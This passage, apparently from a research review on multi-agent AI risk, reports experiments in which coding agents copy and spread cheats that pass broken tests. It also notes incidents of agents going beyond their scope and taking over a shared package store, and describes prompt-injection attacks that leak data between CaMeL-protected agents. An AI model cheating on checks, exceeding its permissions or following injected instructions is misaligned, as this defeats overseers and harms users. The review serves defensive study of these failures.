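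However, most agents also copied a cheat that the file had labelled "rejected" from the start. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file (34%) cheated. Lone agents cheated in 12 of 60 cases after seeing a working cheat with no author or label, compared with 4 of 60 without seeing one. Adding that the cheat came from an accepted teammate made no difference. Seeing a working cheat is therefore enough to lead some agents to cheat, even without any sign of approval. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting a rejected cheat from the shared file stops the spread.

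Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the file had already labelled accepted. With one unlabelled cheat in view, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. The position of the warning may also matter, because a note in the file above an honest agent's code had almost no effect.

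The habit of cheating carried over to new problems, but mostly within a single conversation. On a second problem with an empty file, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen a cheat accepted, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Restarting agents between tasks may therefore remove most of the effect, as long as the notes they inherit do not contain the cheat itself.

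### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each had one planted cheater, 64 planted honest agents, and 191 live agents that saw their six neighbours' unlabelled code from the previous round. On the first problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, cheating among the live agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Warnings from the honest agents limited cheating to 12%.

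Agents cheated 44% of the time when they had a cheating neighbour and 2% of the time when they didn't. These figures are weaker causal evidence than the planted files, because Vaid did not choose which agents had a cheating neighbour after the first round. Warnings, for example, could make an agent less likely to cheat and also reduce the number of cheaters around it.

The planted cheater also can't explain most of the first wave, in which 11% of the 191 live agents cheated. It had only six neighbours, so at most six agents, or about 3%, could have copied it directly. Some of the others may have cheated because they saw honest code fail. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did when the file was empty. The contagion threshold for worms does not apply directly here, because it assumes that infection comes only from an infected neighbour.

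On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Whether a cheat spreads through a network therefore depends heavily on the task, and two problems are too few to show which tasks are at risk.

### How far the results apply outside the laboratory

All the experiments used programming problems that no agent could pass honestly. Agents do face such tasks in practice, as OpenAI's did in ExploitGym, but most work can be done honestly. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results are little help in estimating how often cheating would start in ordinary work. An agent willing to write a special case for a broken test might also still refuse to break into a company.

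The good result for Claude Opus 5.5 may not hold on other tasks either. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier version, Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

The evidence is stronger that testing an agent alone can miss how it will behave in a team. Luna cheated only 7% of the time when tested alone without the sentence about acceptance. Vaid recommends letting agents see one another's graded work during tests, and labelling code "accepted" only after it has also passed hidden tests, so that cheats are not accepted in the first place.

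### Stopping an error after others have read it

By the time a hidden test catches a cheat or an honest mistake, other agents may already have used the faulty output. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that works out which agents the output has reached and blocks their risky actions while letting other work continue.

In one demonstration, an assistant in a smart-home service read a corrupted schedule and began switching the wrong lamp. When an alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work, it had sent seven wrong commands and another 13 were still to come. Rejecting the schedule then stopped none of the 13, because the assistant had the schedule in memory. Blocking all device commands stopped them, but it also stopped ten correct commands from an unrelated agent.

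To record what each agent reads, Airlock passes all of the agent's messages, file reads and outside actions through a control program on its machine. The program logs them and can hold them back. A central controller combines the logs into a graph, with an arrow from one agent to another wherever the second used the first's output.

Suppose a chain of shops uses five agents. At 10:00 a forecaster puts a decimal point in the wrong place and predicts ten times the real demand. The others then do the following:

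- The buyer reads the forecast at 10:02 and plans to send a supplier order at 10:10.
- The assistant, which answers questions from staff, reads the forecast at 10:03 and plans to change the website's prices at 10:12.
- The haulage agent reads the buyer's draft order at 10:04 and plans to book lorries at 10:15.
- The payroll agent read a list of overtime from the buyer at 9:55 and plans to pay wages at 10:20.

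At 10:05 an alert identifies the forecast as wrong. Airlock marks the forecast as tainted, then marks anything that used a tainted item after that item became tainted. This adds the buyer, the assistant and the haulage agent. The payroll agent used the buyer's work at 9:55, seven minutes before the buyer read the forecast, so it stays clean. A search that ignored the times would have marked the payroll agent too and stopped the wages unnecessarily.

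Airlock can then respond in two ways. By default, it uses full quarantine, which pauses every tainted agent and holds its pending actions. The alternative, the optimised cut, blocks only the routes by which the error could reach actions the operator has marked as protected. In this example, the protected actions are supplier orders, lorry bookings, price changes and wages.

To choose the cut, the controller gives each available switch a cost c, based on how much sound work it would interrupt. It then picks the set of switches C that minimises

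the sum of c(a) over every switch a in C,

provided that no route remains from a tainted agent to a protected action. Suppose withdrawing a permission costs 0.5, holding messages between two agents costs 0.5, pausing the buyer or the haulage agent costs 2 each, and pausing the assistant costs 6 because staff rely on it. Withdrawing the permissions to order, book lorries and change prices costs 1.5. One route is still open, because the buyer could send the payroll agent a new overtime list based on the bad forecast. Holding the buyer's messages to the payroll agent closes it and brings the total to 2. Pausing all three agents would close the same routes at a cost of 10.

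| Planned action | Stop the forecaster only | Stop everyone | Full quarantine | Optimised cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong supplier order | Goes ahead | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Lorries for that order | Goes ahead | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Wrong website prices | Goes ahead | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Answers to staff | Continue, some wrong | Stop | Stop | Continue, some wrong |
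| Wages | Paid | Stopped | Paid | Paid |

A switch helps only if it takes effect in time. The controller counts on one only if

time now + 0.05 s + L < d,

where L is the time the switch needs to take effect, 0.4 seconds by default, and d is the earliest moment the action could happen. The supplier order is five minutes away, so there is plenty of time. If the price change were due 0.3 seconds after the alert, the controller could not count on stopping it.

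Agents also keep working while the switches take effect, so one might read the forecast just before a hold reaches it. Under the optimised cut, Airlock therefore starts with wider temporary holds. It waits until every machine involved confirms that its switches are on, reads each log up to that confirmation, and updates the list of tainted agents. It then releases the holds it does not need. Zhan and colleagues prove that no tainted agent can carry out a protected action after this point, assuming that the alert named the true source and that every outside action goes through the control programs.

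### How Airlock performed

In one set of tests, language-model agents used a shared calendar to prepare three real meeting rooms and a lobby. The calendar contained a false booking, and every model that read the booking accepted it. Without containment, the agents then wrongly switched lamps and posted announcements. With either version of Airlock, they took no wrong protected actions after the alert. Under the optimised cut, the assistant still answered five of six user questions correctly, while under full quarantine it answered none.

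Zhan and colleagues also compared Airlock with the controls in Google's A2A and LangGraph, two common kits for building agent systems. For these tests they used scripted agents so that every method faced the same errors.

| Method | Runs with no tainted protected action after the alert | Sound work kept without redoing it (median) |
|---|---|---|
| A2A, cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| A2A, cancel every agent | 42 of 42 | 0% |
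| LangGraph, return to an earlier checkpoint | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, optimised cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

Another drawback of going back to a checkpoint is that agents repeat actions they have already taken. In these tests they repeated 25 outside actions. Some repeats are harmless, such as switching on a lamp twice, but an agent could also pay an invoice twice.

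Most of the benefit seems to come from tracing which agent read what, rather than from optimising the cut. A simpler version that held tainted files and actions without pausing any agent also succeeded in all 54 runs of a second comparison. It kept 94% of sound work and sent about a quarter as many control messages as the optimised cut. The team had predicted that the optimised cut would contain the error in more runs than this version when faulty agents were actively spreading it, but there was no difference. The optimised cut did much better than full quarantine only when faulty agents kept starting new tasks at the highest rate tested, where it kept all the sound work and full quarantine kept 54%.

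With logging, each handover between agents took 165 to 836 milliseconds, compared with 7 to 50 on A2A. The team had predicted an increase of at most three times, but in one comparison it was about twelve. The total time for a job stayed within 8.5% of the usual, because the agents spent most of it on other work.

Airlock failed when the team scaled it to 63 agents. The central controller could not read the logs fast enough and fell behind by up to about 90 seconds. Tainted actions got through in 21 of 22 runs. The controller never wrongly reported that it had contained the error, but an operator would have had to stop the agents some other way. The team puts the current limit at roughly ten agents on three machines, while OpenAI's message board had about 1,200 agents. They suggest splitting the log-reading among several controllers but have not yet tested this.

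### What Airlock needs from an alert

The main tests gave Airlock a correct alert that named the source of the error. In practice, an operator may notice only a symptom, such as an absurd supplier order. Airlock can trace backwards from a symptom, but in each of 36 test runs it ranked the symptom as the most likely source and the true origin second. In 27 runs, starting from the symptom was still enough to keep the error from reaching protected actions. In the other nine, the error had begun in a plan that several groups of agents used, and it reached protected actions through groups that Airlock had not checked.

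Airlock's own detectors caught 35 of 36 faults in which agents exceeded their permissions or time limits. They would not catch the bad forecast, since the forecaster was allowed to write forecasts. Cheats that pass the automatic check also go unnoticed unless a hidden test or an honest agent raises an alert. Tracing from one known cheat would miss agents that started cheating on their own, as many in Vaid's networks seem to have done.

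Containment does not repair what an agent remembers. In the smart-home service, the assistant gave no correct answers after the late alert, even though Airlock had stopped its wrong lamp commands. Airlock also marks agents that read a faulty item, even if they ignored it. In a trial with three coding agents, three outdated texts led it to mark 11 of 22 messages as tainted. The marks stayed even when an agent had read the text to correct it. People would need a way to clear agents and files after checking them.

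The system also assumes that agents do not attack the controls. OpenAI's agents took over the package store they were using to communicate. If the logs don't cover a shared service like that, or an agent can change the logs, the graph will be missing arrows and Airlock will treat tainted agents as clean.

### Failures with no faulty output to trace

Airlock deals with propagation, where an error passes from one agent to the next, but other failures have no error to trace. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes miscoordination between agents with compatible goals, conflict between agents with opposing goals, and collusion, where agents cooperate in a way that harms others. Ordinary programs can miscoordinate too, as the two Amazon processes did when they emptied an address record.

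*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes such failures in an imagined electricity grid run by AI agents. Its scenarios include trading agents that follow one another and make prices unstable, and agents that keep prices high without any explicit agreement. These are thought experiments, so they show how a failure could arise but not how likely it is.

Tracing would not help when every agent has worked correctly. Suppose 10,000 homes each have an agent that charges a battery at 3 kilowatts for an hour when electricity is cheapest. If the price is lowest at 2 a.m., they all start at once and draw 30 megawatts. A local network built for 20 megawatts fails, although every agent read the price correctly and did what its owner wanted. Changing the rule they all follow would prevent this. If the agents spread their starting times evenly over three one-hour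 slots, they draw 10 megawatts at a time.

Copies of one model are especially likely to act alike, which weakens checks that rely on several agents. Suppose three reviewers vote on whether a piece of work is sound, and each has an independent 10% chance of missing a certain fault. The majority misses it 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of the time. If all three are copies that always miss the same faults, the majority misses it 10% of the time, the same as a single reviewer.

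Using different models helps only where their weaknesses differ. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty tests that Luna cheated on, so one Claude agent in a team of Luna agents might have posted a warning in time, though Vaid tested the models separately. The false calendar booking misled every model that read it, including models from four developers. Checking the calendar against a second record of the bookings would help more with that kind of error than adding another model.

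### When agents belong to different organisations

Airlock's controller can see every log and hold any agent's actions, which normally requires one organisation to run the whole system. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, prepared by the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much control their participants share. In the simplest case, one organisation governs every agent. In a federated system, several organisations agree on common rules, but each controls only its own agents. In an open environment, such as the public internet, no central authority governs the agents.

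Suppose the haulage agent in the earlier example belongs to a separate company. When the alert arrives at 10:05, the shops' controller can tell that the buyer's draft order left their company a minute earlier. It can't tell whether the haulage agent has read the order or passed it to a subcontractor, and it can't hold the booking, so the shops have to ask the haulier to stop.

The haulier may have good reasons to hesitate. If cancelling costs it $200 and the unnecessary lorries would cost the shops $2,000, cancelling is better for the two companies together but worse for the haulier unless the shops pay. The haulier also has to decide whether the alert is genuine, since a rival could send false ones to disrupt its business. The companies can settle both questions in advance with a contract that sets out who may send an alert, what the recipient must put on hold, for how long, and who pays.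 They would also need to keep compatible logs.

No such contract exists among strangers on the open internet. AISI, for example, needed GitHub's help to clean up after its agents, and an operator with less standing might have waited longer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* concludes that controls at this level increasingly depend on public infrastructure and collective action, which no single company can provide.

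### Caps on the blast radius

A cap fixed in advance avoids some of these problems because it doesn't need an alert or a trace. OWASP, an open community that publishes widely used security guidance, lists cascading failures among the ten main risks from AI agents. Its recommended defences include setting a maximum blast radius before deployment and checking every sensitive tool call against written rules. Some developers already use related limits. Anthropic's framework for managed agents, for example, restricts how many agents can run in one session and how far they can pass work on.

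There is little evidence that caps reduce cascading failures. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) names a real incident for six of its ten risks, but not for cascading failures. More than 100 researchers and practitioners contributed to the list, and an expert board reviewed it (OWASP, 2025). That shows broad agreement that cascades are worth preparing for, but not how much a cap reduces them. Zhan and colleagues' tests do not show this either, because they mostly measured responses to an alert.

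A cap on refunds can limit the loss from a faulty agent. Suppose an agent issues 600 wrong refunds of $50 each hour and nobody notices for three hours. The company loses $90,000, but a cap of $5,000 a day would have limited the loss to $5,000. If the company runs 100 copies of the agent and all have the same fault, separate caps allow a loss of $500,000 a day. A single cap for all the copies would be safer, but if genuine refunds come to $200,000 a day, the company can't set the cap below that without refusing some of them.

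Caps are therefore most useful for actions that are rare in normal work and very damaging when they go wrong. PocketOS's agent had no routine reason to delete a live database, so a cap of zero deletions without a person's approval would barely have affected its normal work. Caps are much less useful against the cheating in Vaid's experiments, where each agent wrote only a few lines of bad code and no single submission would have come near a sensible cap.

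## Formal limits on delegated authority

A cap on one agent is much less useful if that agent can hand its task to another with wider powers. In *Bounded Agents* (August 2026), the independent researcher Xabier Muruaga sets out rules under which delegation can never increase the damage an agent could do, and proves this in only a few lines.

### The parts of the model

Work passes along a chain p₀, p₁, …, pₙ. The person p₀ starts the task, and each later member is an agent that received its part of the work from the member before it. A gateway outside the agents checks each action and keeps the accounts, so agents cannot change their own limits.

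Each agent's scope lists the resources it may use, the types of action it may take, the classes of data it may handle, and the combinations of actions it must not perform in one session. When an agent delegates, the gateway gives the new agent only what appears both in the delegator's scope and in the new agent's role. For resources, that means

R(pᵢ) = R(pᵢ₋₁) ∩ R_role(pᵢ),

where ∩ means "in both sets". Forbidden combinations can only accumulate.

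*Agent-ZTA* (2026) treats the narrowing of delegated authority as an established constraint, and adds that a valid credential does not show that an agent may later still use every permission it grants. Deciding which of two permissions is narrower can be hard. In an example from *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), "read customer case 123" is narrower than "read all support records", but someone has to define how software compares the two. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) notes that limiting an agent's resources is easier than limiting its actions.

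Each resource r also has a damage value, blast(r), between 0 and 1. Each agent has a ceiling B(pᵢ) on the total damage it may cause, and a running total U(pᵢ) of the budget already used. A delegate's ceiling can't be higher than its delegator's, and its running total starts from whatever the delegator has used. An agent's maximum blast radius is then

BR(pᵢ) = every r in R(pᵢ) for which blast(r) ≤ B(pᵢ) − U(pᵢ).

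This is a set of resources, unlike the weighted sum that measured blast radius in the payroll example.

### The theorem and its proof

The theorem states that BR(pᵢ) ⊆ BR(pᵢ₋₁), so anything a delegate can damage, its delegator could have damaged too. The proof is by induction, which means proving the first step and then showing that the same reasoning works for every later one:

1. When p₀ delegates to p₁, all of p₁'s resources come from p₀'s scope.
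2. The ceiling of p₁ is no higher than that of p₀, and its running total is no lower, so p₁ has no more budget left.
3. Any resource that p₁ has enough budget to affect is therefore one that p₀ could afford as well.
4. Every resource in BR(p₁) passes both tests for p₀, so it is also in BR(p₀).
5. The same rules govern the delegation from pᵢ₋₁ to pᵢ, so steps 1 to 4 apply there too. Each set lies inside the one before it, all the way along the chain.

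Muruaga also ran 99 test scenarios with chains of two to eight steps, and the software gave the expected answer in all of them. This is evidence that the code follows the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules are sufficient.

### An example with three agents

A coordinator agent preparing for a customer meeting delegates research to an analyst, which delegates the booking to a scheduler. Muruaga's illustrative damage values are 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared team document, 0.72 for a customer record and 0.88 for the production database. The ceiling starts at 1 and shrinks to 70% at each delegation, the paper's default. The coordinator has already changed one calendar entry, which used 0.14.

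| Agent | Resources in scope | Ceiling | Used | Left | Maximum blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | All four | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 | Calendar, document, customer record |
| Analyst | Calendar, document, customer record | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.56 | Calendar, document |
| Scheduler | Calendar, document | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.35 | Calendar |

An attacker who took over the scheduler could damage only the calendar. But the limits also block legitimate work. The analyst can't use the customer record, even though it is in scope, because doing so requires 0.72 and the analyst has only 0.56 left. After six delegations the ceiling would be 0.7⁶, or about 0.12, which is too low for a single calendar change.

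An operator can avoid this by giving every agent in the chain the same ceiling. The theorem still holds, but the last agent can then do as much damage as the first.

### A shared service outside the model

Suppose the calendar server emails a copy of each entry to everyone invited, including people outside the company. Nobody listed outgoing email as a resource, and it was not in the scope of any of the three agents. If the scheduler puts confidential text in an entry and invites an outsider, the server sends the text using its own credential. The gateway records damage of 0.14 for a permitted calendar change, but Muruaga's table assigns 0.78 to an external email, more than twice what the scheduler had left.

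The theorem is still true. The scheduler's set contains only the calendar, and it lies inside the analyst's set, which lies inside the coordinator's. The limit failed in practice because the list of resources left out an indirect path. OpenAI's package store created the same kind of gap.

The operator could correct the model by valuing a calendar change at 0.78, but then neither the analyst nor the scheduler could book anything. Blocking outside invitations at the server would be better, because it would make the original value of 0.14 reasonable again.

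### Who sets the damage values, and do small harms add up?

The operator sets the values when deploying the system. Muruaga suggests scoring each resource from 0 to 1 on how many people or systems it affects, how hard the damage is to reverse, and how sensitive the data is, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. A customer record scores 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0, which gives

0.4 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.72.

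A hospital might prefer weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, which raise the customer record to 0.86 and lower an external email from 0.78 to 0.64, reversing their order. The theorem holds with either set of weights, and would hold even if somebody valued the production database at 0.01, provided that the whole chain used the same figure.

Small harms add up along a chain because each one uses some of the budget. The scheduler's remaining 0.35 allows two more calendar changes but not three. But the scale is poorly suited to addition. Seven calendar changes total 0.98, which ranks them as worse than destroying the production database, at 0.88.

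The list of forbidden combinations covers other actions that are far worse together than apart, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an external message. A second theorem in *Bounded Agents* shows that if every prohibited outcome requires a combination on the list, and the gateway checks actions one at a time, no sequence of permitted actions can produce a prohibited outcome. This guarantee depends on the list being complete. In a test with 544 attempts to steal data, the full list blocked all of them, but 39.9% succeeded after Muruaga removed one pair of actions.

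Damage can also add up across agents working in parallel. If the analyst delegates to ten schedulers and each has a separate account with 0.35 left, they can spend 3.5 in total, although the analyst had only 0.56. The theorem still holds for each of the ten chains. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) points out that narrowing cannot settle which of two delegates gets the last unit of a shared budget. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* therefore requires that the budgets of parallel delegates sum to no more than their delegator has left. This requirement does not cover harm spread over several sessions, and in Muruaga's own tests an attack split between two sessions got through.

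Muruaga measured how much the rules reduced task completion on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office tasks, such as paying bills and answering email, with attacks hidden in material that the agent reads. Across 949 pairings of a task with an attack, completion fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve some of them. But data theft fell to zero, even when Muruaga forced the agent to issue the attacker's command. The rules were much weaker against attacks that need only one permitted action, 60.4% of which still succeeded in another benchmark.

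### Proofs about which machines can reach one another

*Bounded Agents* takes the list of resources as given. An automated reachability proof, which uses a network's settings to work out which machines can reach which others, can help check that list. *Reachability Analysis for AWS-based Networks* (Backes, Bayless and colleagues) describes Tiros, a tool Amazon built for networks in its cloud. Tiros models a customer's network by combining a snapshot of it with more than 240 rules about how Amazon's network components behave. The customer asks a question, such as whether any machine accepts remote logins from the internet. A solver, which is a program that searches for logical proofs, then either finds a route or proves that the model contains none.

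Tiros sends no traffic and instead treats the addresses, ports and protocol of a data packet as unknowns. These take up 104 bits in its simplified packet, so one proof covers all 2¹⁰⁴ combinations (about 2 × 10³¹), far more than anyone could test individually.

On 10,000 customer snapshots, the faster of two solvers took a median of 1.4 seconds and at most 2.6 seconds per snapshot. Large networks can take much longer to check. The same solver took almost an hour on one artificial network of 10,000 machines, while the other took 81 seconds. The check itself doesn't prevent the agent from completing tasks, because it examines the settings rather than the agent's actions, but closing a route it finds might remove something a task needs.

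A check like this is well suited to catching the mistake behind the Claude incidents, where both companies wrongly believed that the test network was closed. It is less certain to catch a case like OpenAI's package store, which opened its own connections to the internet. A map of packet routes would show one route from the agents to the store and another from the store to the internet, but someone would still have to add a rule that the store can pass effects from one route to the other.

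According to Bayless et al. in *Debugging Network Reachability with Blocked Paths*, Amazon later built the same model into Reachability Analyzer, a customer tool that shows a feasible path when one exists. AWS's *How Reachability Analyzer works* lists several gaps, including a lack of support for firewall rules based on lists of domain names, which are a natural way to restrict an agent to approved websites. An agent's reach also depends on more than network routes. *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning* notes that preventing a user from gaining extra privileges often requires analysing relationships between resources in different services.

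### CaMeL and the origin of data

A formal proof about a network does not distinguish a useful email from a harmful one sent over the same connection. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, restricts what an agent may do with the information it reads. It defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page to trick an agent into following them.

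*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains CaMeL's design with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder. A planner model sees only the request and writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the address. The software running the program labels every value with its origin. Because the address came from an email that an attacker could have written, a rule can block the reminder or require the user to confirm the address.

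Text in the email therefore can't add a step to the program, such as forwarding the whole inbox. But it can still change the address, so CaMeL also needs the labels and rules.

The rules can prevent an agent from completing ordinary tasks. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, cite a 67% completion rate for CaMeL on AgentDojo. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, tested an adapted version of CaMeL and found that it stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, or 30%. Different set-ups may explain much of that gap. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, isolated the effect of the rules by switching them on and off. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 banking runs without the rules and 18 of 48 with them.

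In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons are unfair to protected agents. The comparisons require the protected agent to finish without human help, but let the unprotected one take important actions that a careful company would have a person approve. When the researchers allowed no approvals for either, an unprotected agent completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks. Fides, a design similar to CaMeL, completed 50.1%, and a version that also told the planner about the rules completed 59.1%. Tracking the origin of data therefore lets agents do more on their own at a company that would otherwise have people approve each important action.

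CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users have to write and maintain the rules and may tire of approving exceptions. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security vendor, add that the design trusts the user's own request and that a program can leak secrets through side effects such as its running time.

Garby and colleagues found errors in CaMeL's tracking. For example, an untrusted value counted as trusted once it was placed inside a piece of text. CaMeL had no formal proof that could have ruled out such errors. Garby and colleagues therefore designed a small programming language in which every value carries a label, and used the proof checker Lean to verify a property called noninterference. Roughly, this means that data can influence a result only if its label allows it or the program explicitly makes an exception.

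The agent completed 36 of the 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2 and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. In both failures, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file described, and the attacker had changed the file. The task required the agent to make an exception for the file's contents, and no label could show that those contents differed from what the user intended.

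### When agents protected by CaMeL delegate

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) showed in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents delegate. They asked three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send Julie a summary of job applicants. One agent fetched the details from a database, the coordinating agent summarised them, and another sent the message. An instruction planted in the database ended up in the request to the last agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Every agent kept to its own plan, but the label marking the text as untrusted was lost as the text passed between them. The gateway in *Bounded Agents*, by contrast, recalculates the limits at every delegation.

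The repair is to send instructions and data separately and keep the labels attached to the data. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the repair. On another benchmark, protecting each agent lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the repair lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, the drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points, so the loss may shrink as models improve.

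In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) check the planner's whole program before any of it runs. This lets them enforce rules about what must eventually happen, such as resolving or escalating every security ticket, which CaMeL's checks on single actions cannot naturally express. Their checker caught all seven unsafe plans they wrote to test such rules, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. CaMeLoT completed 51 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks and CaMeL completed 49, so checking in advance did not noticeably reduce the number of completed tasks.

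None of these designs closely fits the 2026 incidents. CaMeL trusts the planner, but the agents from OpenAI and Anthropic decided on their own to go out of scope, without hidden text from an attacker prompting them. CaMeL might have slowed the recruitment on OpenAI's message board, since a planner that never reads other agents' messages can't follow their suggestions. However, a planner that writes its program before seeing any results would do badly at a hacking test, where each step depends on what the last one found.

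### The gap between a model and a running system

All Things Distributed's *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning* (2019) described the results of Amazon's tools as provable "with mathematical certainty". The usual objection is that this certainty applies to a model of the system, which can differ from the real system that attackers and faulty agents act on. For example, the calendar server was missing from the list of resources, Amazon's tool cannot read some firewall rules, and CaMeL's labels were lost in a handover. A proof may even make things worse if people stop looking for such gaps because of it.

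Defenders of formal methods reply that a proof rules out a whole class of error, while a test covers only the cases somebody tried. If a system follows the rules in *Bounded Agents*, no chain of delegations can widen an agent's scope, however long the chain or clever the agents. Garby and colleagues also narrowed the gap between the proof and the running system by proving their theorems about the same program that runs the agent. They still have to assume that developers label data sources correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool.

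A proof also makes its assumptions easier to find. The proof in *Bounded Agents* limits real damage only if scopes narrow at each step, running totals carry over, all agents use the same damage values, every action passes through the gateway, and the list of resources includes indirect effects. Suppose these conditions are independent, and that in some company's system each of the first four has a 95% chance of holding but the list has only a 60% chance of being complete. The chance that all five hold is then 0.95⁴ × 0.6, or about 49%. Making one of the first four certain raises this to 51%, while raising the list's chance to 95% raises it to 77%.

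That company should therefore spend most of its effort on the list. It could rerun a reachability check whenever the network changes, and raise an alert whenever a shared service contacts a system not on the list. In the calendar example, this alert would have gone off the first time the server emailed an outsider, even though the gateway had recorded only a permitted change.
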